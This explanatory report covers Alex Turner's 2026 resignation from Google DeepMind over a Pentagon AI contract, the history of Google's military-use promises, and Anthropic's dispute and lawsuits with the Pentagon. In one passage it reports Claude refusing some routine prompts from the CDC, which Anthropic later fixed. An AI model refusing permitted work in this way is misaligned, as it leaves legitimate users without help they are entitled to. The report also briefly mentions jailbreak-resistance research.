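# Alex Turner's Resignation from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon Deal

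## What happened, and who is Alex Turner?

Alex Turner is an AI safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, in June 2026. He left over an agreement that lets the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Google's AI for classified work without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The press reported the agreement on 27 April. Turner's last day was 9 June, according to the author's note under his article *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). On 15 July he explained his reasons at length in an essay on his website, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), which he also posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

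Most accounts date the resignation to July, when the essay made it widely known. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists it under 15 July in its public database of AI incidents, as *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article in an Indian newspaper, also reported the resignation as new. By then Turner had left five weeks earlier, and the deal was at least eleven weeks old.

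### Turner's research before 2026

Turner's field is AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In his doctoral dissertation at Oregon State University, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asked whether engineers could build capable AI agents that have limited effects on the world and do not gather power on their own initiative, even if nobody has fully solved alignment. His proposed method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. For example, this gives a robot crossing a room a reason not to push a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved.

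*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains the theorems that make up the better-known half of Turner's doctoral work. He and his co-authors proved that in many simple mathematical environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually includes staying switched on. In October 2024, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper, because readers might take a result about perfectly optimal agents as a forecast about the systems that companies train.

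He also interned for several summers and completed a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and is a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. Turner asked him for help in February 2026. The information about the internships and postdoc comes from Turner himself, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* separately acknowledges the centre's support for him.

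In 2023 Turner moved from theory to experiments. Working partly with junior researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment, he helped popularise steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activity while it runs, to shift its output in a chosen direction, for instance from hostile to friendly. In its profile *Alex Turner*, MATS now calls the technique a staple.

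By November 2023 he was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one project there, published as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), he and his colleagues trained models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains something irrelevant, such as a hint of what the user believes or the elaborate text people add to trick a model into answering a harmful request. A variant that the team introduced cut the success rate of such tricks against Gemma 2 27B, one of Google's open models, from 71% to about 14% on one test, and the model still answered harmless questions about as often as before. This was not policy work, and Turner, one of hundreds of research scientists, had no formal say over whom Google sold to.

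### Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Alphabet

Alphabet is the parent company of Google, and Google DeepMind and Google Cloud are two divisions of Google. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other big AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google Cloud rents out computing power and software to customers that include governments. TIME reported in 2024 that the services Google Cloud sold to several governments and militaries included AI developed inside DeepMind. Because Google Cloud sells the models that DeepMind builds, a DeepMind researcher who objects to a customer has to persuade somebody above both divisions.

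In the spring of 2026, Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Thomas Kurian was chief executive of Google Cloud. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's thirtieth employee by Turner's count, was Google's chief scientist, covering both Google DeepMind and a separate research division. He also co-led the Gemini project.

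Two of the four had different jobs by the end of the summer. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, 9to5Google reported in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Dean left to start a company in which Google is investing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its operations. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running it day to day. If so, Hassabis had a smaller part in daily management in the spring than his title implied, though we can't infer much from this about his influence with Pichai.

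### The terms of the dispute

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. For example, a drone might circle above a road and fire at anything its camera classifies as an army truck. If an operator approves every shot, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how much software helps the operator aim.

Mass surveillance means collecting data on whole populations rather than on identified suspects. For example, a government might store the movements of every phone in a city, instead of police getting a warrant to follow one suspect's phone.

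In a footnote to his essay, Turner explains that his worry is, strictly speaking, AI profiling, although he often uses the more familiar word "surveillance". An agency can profile people using data it already has. For example, it could have an AI system use a few years of people's social media posts and shopping records to work out which of them probably dislike the government. A ban on collecting new data would still allow this use of existing data.

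Classified networks are the separate computer systems that governments use for secret work. They are much like a laptop that never goes online, where a program still runs but the company that made it can't see what the owner does with it. Turner says he is guessing, but he thinks the Pentagon runs Gemini in roughly this way, on servers with no connection to Google.

"All lawful use" is a contract standard under which the government may use an AI system for anything it considers legal. Google's contract reportedly includes the phrase "any lawful government purpose". If a van-hire firm lets customers do anything legal with its vans, it has no grounds for complaint when one is used for a job the firm's owner finds repugnant, unless the contract rules out that kind of job. People in this dispute call such an exclusion a red line when a company commits to it in advance. A government differs from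 a van customer because its own lawyers decide much of what the law allows its armed forces to do, often in secret.

### The evidence and its limits

Much of what outsiders know about the months before the deal comes from Turner, who is a party to the dispute. Anyone can check some of his account, because he has published the contract terms he proposed, and Dean's signature on a court filing in support of the AI company Anthropic is public. Independent press reports support other parts. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the letter in which some 600 employees urged Google's leadership to refuse classified work, which Turner says he signed, and the *New York Times* obtained passages of a petition to Dean that Turner organised. He and everyone else outside the negotiations depend on journalists' reports for the wording of the contract itself.

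Turner quotes nobody's private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly," he writes in the essay, adding that the rule kept him from using material that would have helped his case. All he discloses about his March lunch with Dean is that he proposed that Dean head a review body for military contracts and that Dean did not take up the idea. This is considerate towards Dean, but readers don't learn what reasons, if any, Dean gave.

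Turner also draws inferences, which he usually marks as his own. He believes his campaign made the Pentagon warier of Google. The *New York Times* reported that Google employees' signatures on the court filing added to some officials' concerns, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind, so his belief has fairly direct support. He also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This inference is weaker, because Pichai could have ignored a threat and the contract would have been the same.

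Few insiders have come forward to confirm or dispute the details, perhaps partly for legal reasons. In an October 2026 BBC report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), employees described contracts that forbid them to criticise the company publicly, and a fear of retaliation. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts and has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. The statement did not address Turner's meetings.

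Other people who resigned have spoken under their own names. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, covered the departure of René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android, Google's phone software. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. These articles show that others shared Turner's objection, but they can't be used to verify what passed between him and Dean or Hassabis. Most of the July coverage can't be used for that either, because it retells his essay.

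Reports differ on how many companies were part of the agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counts eight, while AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) counts seven. Turner quotes a list from a Pentagon official that has eight names.

### Timeline, January to October 2026

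| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Pentagon gives its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. | Turner's essay |
| Late January | After immigration officers kill Renée Good and Alex Pretti, Turner looks into Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. | Turner's essay |
| 9 February | Turner contacts Dean. At Dean's suggestion he then emails Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian, asking Google to stop serving the department. | Turner's essay |
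| 11 February | Google withdraws from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. | Bloomberg, as quoted in Turner's essay |
| 25–27 February | The Pentagon presses Anthropic to drop its red lines by Friday the 27th. Anthropic refuses, and OpenAI announces its own deal that Friday. About 250 Google employees sign Turner's petition to Dean. | Turner's essay |
| 9 March | Dean and Turner sign an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their view, in support of Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. | Turner's essay |
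| 17 March | Turner has lunch with Dean in Mountain View, California. | Turner's essay |
| 1 April | Turner messages Hassabis about the Framework, his 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. | Turner's essay |
| 27 April | The press reports that Google has signed a classified agreement. More than 600 employees have just asked Pichai to refuse such work. | Turner's essay; IBTimes UK |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with Google and other companies for AI on classified networks. | EconoTimes |
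| 5 May | DeepMind staff in Britain ask management to recognise two unions. | AFP |
| 9 June | Turner's last day at Google DeepMind. | Turner's article |
| 12 June | TechRadar, a technology news site, reports Mayrhofer's resignation. | Collins |
| 15 July | Turner publishes his essay. | Turner's website |
| 5 August | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive, and Google announces Dean's departure. | Axios |
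| October | Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and then Liguori resign from Google DeepMind over its military work. | Slashdot; Biddle |

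## What had DeepMind and Google promised about military use?

Turner's central complaint is that Google and DeepMind broke promises about military use. The promises, made between 2014 and 2018, differ considerably in what they cover and whether anyone could enforce them.

### The condition on the sale of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that, under the acquisition agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Neither company later made as broad a promise. The condition covered intelligence as well as military uses and, at least in Hassabis's wording, had no exception for harmless ones, such as scheduling appointments at a military hospital.

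The agreement is not public, so we can't tell whether Hassabis was quoting a clause or summarising one. In an interview that Turner reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the interviewer described the promise as part of a contract Hassabis had signed, and Hassabis didn't correct this. That is some evidence that the promise was contractual, though people often let an interviewer's premise pass.

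A second contract from the same negotiations is better documented. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for 1843 magazine, described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that both sides signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of the core technology of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. AGI is a hypothetical program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. One of Hodson's anonymous sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. Hodson's account doesn't mention military use, so it is unclear whether the board had any say over sales to armed forces.

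Even a well-drafted clause would have been hard to enforce, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and Google owned DeepMind from 2014. The condition had evidently stopped working by 2024, when TIME reported that Google Cloud was selling militaries services that included DeepMind's AI. The interviewer attributed this to DeepMind having "restructured" since signing, which doesn't make clear whether the two sides cancelled the condition, let it lapse or ignored it.

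DeepMind had already struggled to guarantee Google's conduct in another field, health care. In 2016 Suleyman, who ran DeepMind's health division, wrote that Google's accounts, products and services would never be linked to the patient data that British hospitals shared with DeepMind. Two years later Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, Hodson found. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and none would without the hospitals' consent. DeepMind had not strictly broken the promise at that point, but Suleyman could no longer guarantee it.

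### Project Maven

Google made its own first commitments on military AI under pressure from its staff. In September 2017 it signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. According to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*, the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, then Google Cloud's chief executive, into a government market dominated by Amazon and Microsoft.

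The press revealed the contract in March 2018. Google's executives said its tools served non-offensive tasks and would help save lives. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) described the programme as one that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Both descriptions may be accurate, because software that picks out a truck in a video can help an operator either avoid the truck or hit it.

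In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and "enforce a clear policy" against building warfare technology (Gray, 2018). By early June more than 4,600 had signed and at least 13 had resigned, according to a source in Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Other reports put the resignations at about a dozen.

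On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven." This gave the protesters less than they had asked for, since Google would keep working on the project for another nine months. People who knew of the decision also told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

### The AI Principles of 2018

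The policy that the protesters had asked for came shortly afterwards, when Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Most of the document consists of seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. The part that matters here is a section with the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
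- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- surveillance technologies that breach "internationally accepted norms", whether they collect information or only use it;
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

In the same document, Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The 2014 condition, as Hassabis worded it, would have ruled out using DeepMind's technology for any of this work.

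The weapons clause also depends on the words "principal purpose or implementation". A missile guidance system clearly falls under it. A general-purpose model such as Gemini has no forbidden principal purpose, even if a customer uses it to choose targets, although one could argue that the customer's system is then a forbidden "implementation". If the clause had still been in force in 2026, Google's lawyers could probably have made a case that a general agreement with the Pentagon complied with it. They would have had a harder time defending an agreement that left Google unable to refuse any lawful use.

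Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But they were company policy, and outsiders could not enforce them. Google also wrote that it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over as long as a decade. A spokesperson said Google withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract fell outside its existing government certifications, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that Google also said it would have bid for portions of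 the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier.

Turner credits the principles with the withdrawal, and they may well have contributed. But Google did not have all the certifications, and only one bidder could win, so it was perhaps not giving up very much. I would therefore not treat the full $10 billion as what Google gave up for its principles.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

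The 2018 pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit outside Google that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute announced it in Stockholm on 18 July, by which time more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The count is now 5,218.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) opposes letting machines decide to kill people, on the moral ground that there might then be nobody to blame for a death. It also argues that such weapons would make killing easier and harder to trace, and could start an arms race. It calls on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because such laws did not exist, the signers promise in the meantime that they "will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

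DeepMind, which builds the models, signed the pledge as an organisation. Its three co-founders signed as individuals, as did Dean, who then led Google's AI research; Common Dreams (2018) named all four among the supporters. Turner's list adds Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research, and Jay Yagnik, a vice president who leads large parts of Google's AI work. Google, which sells the models, does not appear on Turner's list as an organisation, so the pledge did not cover the company.

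The signers set up no body to check on one another and no penalty for breaking the pledge. They wrote only that they would hold themselves "to a high standard". They also didn't define "support". An engineer who writes the firing software for an autonomous drone clearly supports an autonomous weapon, but it is less clear whether an engineer does so by training a general-purpose model that an air force later installs in the drone. Turner and the signers who stayed at Google may read the word differently. The pledge mentions mass surveillance only as something that would make autonomous weapons more dangerous, so a signer could help an agency profile a whole population without breaking it.

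### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were seeking a legal structure that would put the laboratory partly beyond Google's control. Hassabis later told his biographer that he had "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that safety would not depend on the good intentions of whoever ran Google.

The negotiations lasted years. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. If Hodson's sources were right that the founders sat on the earlier board and that a contract backed it, the new board was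 a much weaker safeguard. It is unclear whether the new board replaced the old one or existed alongside it.

The board of an independent DeepMind could have refused to supply Google Cloud, or attached conditions, which might have kept its technology from the Pentagon. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and the board would have had to bargain with the parent company that DeepMind relied on for money and computing power.

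Hassabis took a different lesson from the failure. He told his biographer that a governance board would probably not do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who write "bright-line principles years in advance" will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He chose instead to build trust with Google's leaders from the inside. Someone with this view has little reason to defend a 2018 list of forbidden applications, which may help explain what he did next.

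### The revision of 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new AI Principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad tenets: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment", and "Collaborative Progress, Together". It also removed the section on applications it would not pursue. The table below compares the 2018 text with the new principles and the post that introduced them.

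| Subject | 2018 | From 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Google refuses AI that is likely to cause overall harm. Where there is a material risk, it proceeds only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risk. | Google assesses whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the potential risks. |
| Weapons | Google refuses weapons and other technology mainly for injuring people. | No equivalent |
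| Surveillance | Google refuses surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | Google refuses AI whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles. | Google's work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles. |
| Human control | AI remains under "appropriate human direction and control". | Google implements "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms. |
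| Type of involvement | Google considers whether it is supplying general-purpose tools or custom work. | Google considers much the same distinction. |
| Government work | Google names five acceptable kinds of military work, as examples. | Companies and governments should together create AI that "supports national security". |

Much of the 2018 text survived in some form. It already included the comparison of benefits with risks, and Hassabis relied on this when he later said that nothing had changed about the principles. But in 2018 Google ruled out weapons before comparing the benefits and risks of other applications. Since 2025 it can make that comparison for a weapon too, and approve it if the expected benefits are large enough.

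The surviving commitment to international law doesn't replace the commitments that were dropped, because governments have not made laws against autonomous weapons. The 2018 pledge called for such laws because there weren't any.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks that companies could now follow. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that "our values and our intent has not changed". In the later interview he said that the world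 had become much more dangerous, and that working with governments also helps Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

The first reason has some merit, because a company that sells a general model often doesn't know what it will be used for, as it would with a custom system. But that is a reason to rewrite the weapons clause to cover what customers do, and Google deleted it. The second reason would matter if the new frameworks restricted weapons, but Hassabis and Manyika did not claim that they did. Only the national security argument really bears on weapons, and even that doesn't explain why Google had to remove the surveillance clause.

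In an interview that April, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suggested another motive. He speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons for the United States, but said he had no inside information.

The announcement was easy to miss. Hassabis and Manyika placed it below news of an annual report and an update to Google's safety framework, and the post never uses the words "weapons" or "surveillance". To see what had changed, readers had to compare the old and new principles themselves or rely on journalists who did, as in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

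### What still bound Google at the start of 2026

Google (2026) wrote in its February 2026 responsibility report that the revised principles continued to guide its work. Google's terms of use also prohibit illegal uses of its services, but they add no restriction when a customer is asking for permission to do anything legal.

Google's internal ethics review could still stop a project. The company withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February after such a review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, though it officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Its entry had already been among the successful submissions. That project's purpose was obvious from its description, but reviewers have far less to go on when a customer wants a general model for purposes it won't disclose. By late February, Google had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and removed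 some restrictions on its models, as Turner told his colleagues at the time.

Only the pledge remained, with its wording unchanged. Before he signed the brief in support of Anthropic in March, Dean repeated on Twitter that he opposed autonomous weapons, and agreed that he strongly opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. But the pledge doesn't cover what a signer should do when their employer is about to sell AI to a military without binding limits on its use.

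## Why did the Pentagon demand "all lawful use", and how did Anthropic and OpenAI respond?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent commanders and senior officials a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest AI models on military systems within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

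A single paragraph near the end led to the dispute. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a supplier's product. Hegseth gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The deadline formally applied to that official, but in practice a company that wanted to keep selling AI to the Pentagon would have to accept the wording.

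Defense One (2026) explained that under the new language, a use of AI only has to meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025, before the memo, to drop all its restrictions if it wanted its model, Claude, on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI. In January, Hegseth extended this demand to every AI supplier, including Google.

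### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument, which he made on X, was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Insults aside, the argument is serious, because voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither has any say over a company's terms of service. If every supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would have to follow different ones for each piece of software.

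However, a company that refuses to sell something for one purpose has a veto only if the customer can't buy it elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry about that. Its staff had used Claude since 2024, and when Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he allowed up to six months for the changeover. In the January memo, he had ordered programme managers to build AI systems from replaceable parts, so that another company could swap in its own without the original contractor's help. This is sensible, but it also weakens the case for uniform terms, because a military that can switch easily between several models can tolerate one supplier that won't do two kinds of work.

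The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail in the middle of an operation. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Such a call could cause a delay while missiles were in the air. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

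Anthropic could not have stopped an operation, because its restrictions were only contractual and it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon had its own version, and its staff and cloud providers tested each new model before using it, so they could have found such refusals in advance.

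### Anthropic's two red lines

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During the negotiations, the company agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

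These red lines were narrower than some of the promises that Google and DeepMind had made. The first, on autonomous weapons, rested largely on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough to control such weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Unlike the moral objection in the 2018 pledge, this objection might disappear with a good enough model. The second red line did not protect people outside the United States.

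Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". This directly challenged "all lawful use", because if the law is out of date, a promise to obey it doesn't protect anyone from those forms of surveillance.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

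If Anthropic refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted.

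At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act.

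The two announcements went far beyond ending a contract. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Rita Lin gave examples of what they would forbid. The National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and on 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all military systems within 180 days.

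### The lawsuits

Congress wrote the supply chain laws to prevent sabotage, such as a hostile government hiding a back door in a router that the Pentagon buys. Hegseth used two of these laws against Anthropic, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under one law, along with the wider bans, before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the designation under the other, a 2018 act, at the federal appeals court in Washington, as *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out. Employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean and Turner, supported Anthropic in an amicus brief.

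The first rulings went in opposite directions. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Michael called her order a "disgrace", and the government appealed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

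When the press reported Google's agreement on 27 April, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms risked losing its military business. A court had temporarily blocked the more frightening threat, that every military contractor would have to cut the company off too. Government lawyers had also retreated from that threat, telling Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Google's executives could reasonably have feared retaliation, but by then they had some evidence that courts would limit it.

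On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

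Lin did not believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, senior officials also discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

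Four weeks later, on 25 September, the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation.

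The two courts applied different laws, but also disagreed about what a supply chain risk is. Lin required some reason to think that the supplier would act as a saboteur, and thought a company that openly states its conditions doesn't behave like one. Katsas considered it enough that the supplier might build its product so that it won't do what the customer wants. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

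Lin's reading fits the purpose of these laws better. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Katsas's reading would also apply to every AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

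On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, having reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the boycott by contractors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

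### What US law permits

Neither case settled whether Anthropic's red lines forbade anything the law allowed. But the law leaves a good deal of room for both uses, so accepting the red lines would have barred the Pentagon from some lawful activities.

AI profiling can use location data that the government buys. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The Stored Communications Act also generally bars phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. But many phone apps collect location data too, and their makers sell it to data brokers, who resell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe *Carpenter*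 required it to get a warrant.

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of location records from a broker. It asks an AI model to find every phone that was at two or more anti-war marches, identify each phone's owner from its overnight location, and estimate how hostile that person is to the government. The agency has tapped no phones and searched no homes. Analysts could already do this for a few dozen people, but a model can do it for millions.

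There are legal arguments against this. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how Americans use their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. But it has exceptions, including for records authorised by another statute and for authorised law enforcement. Intelligence agencies also have internal rules on collecting information about Americans. A court might well find the programme illegal if somebody managed to sue, but the people in the database probably wouldn't know they were in it. Until a court ruled, the government's own lawyers would decide what "lawful" meant.

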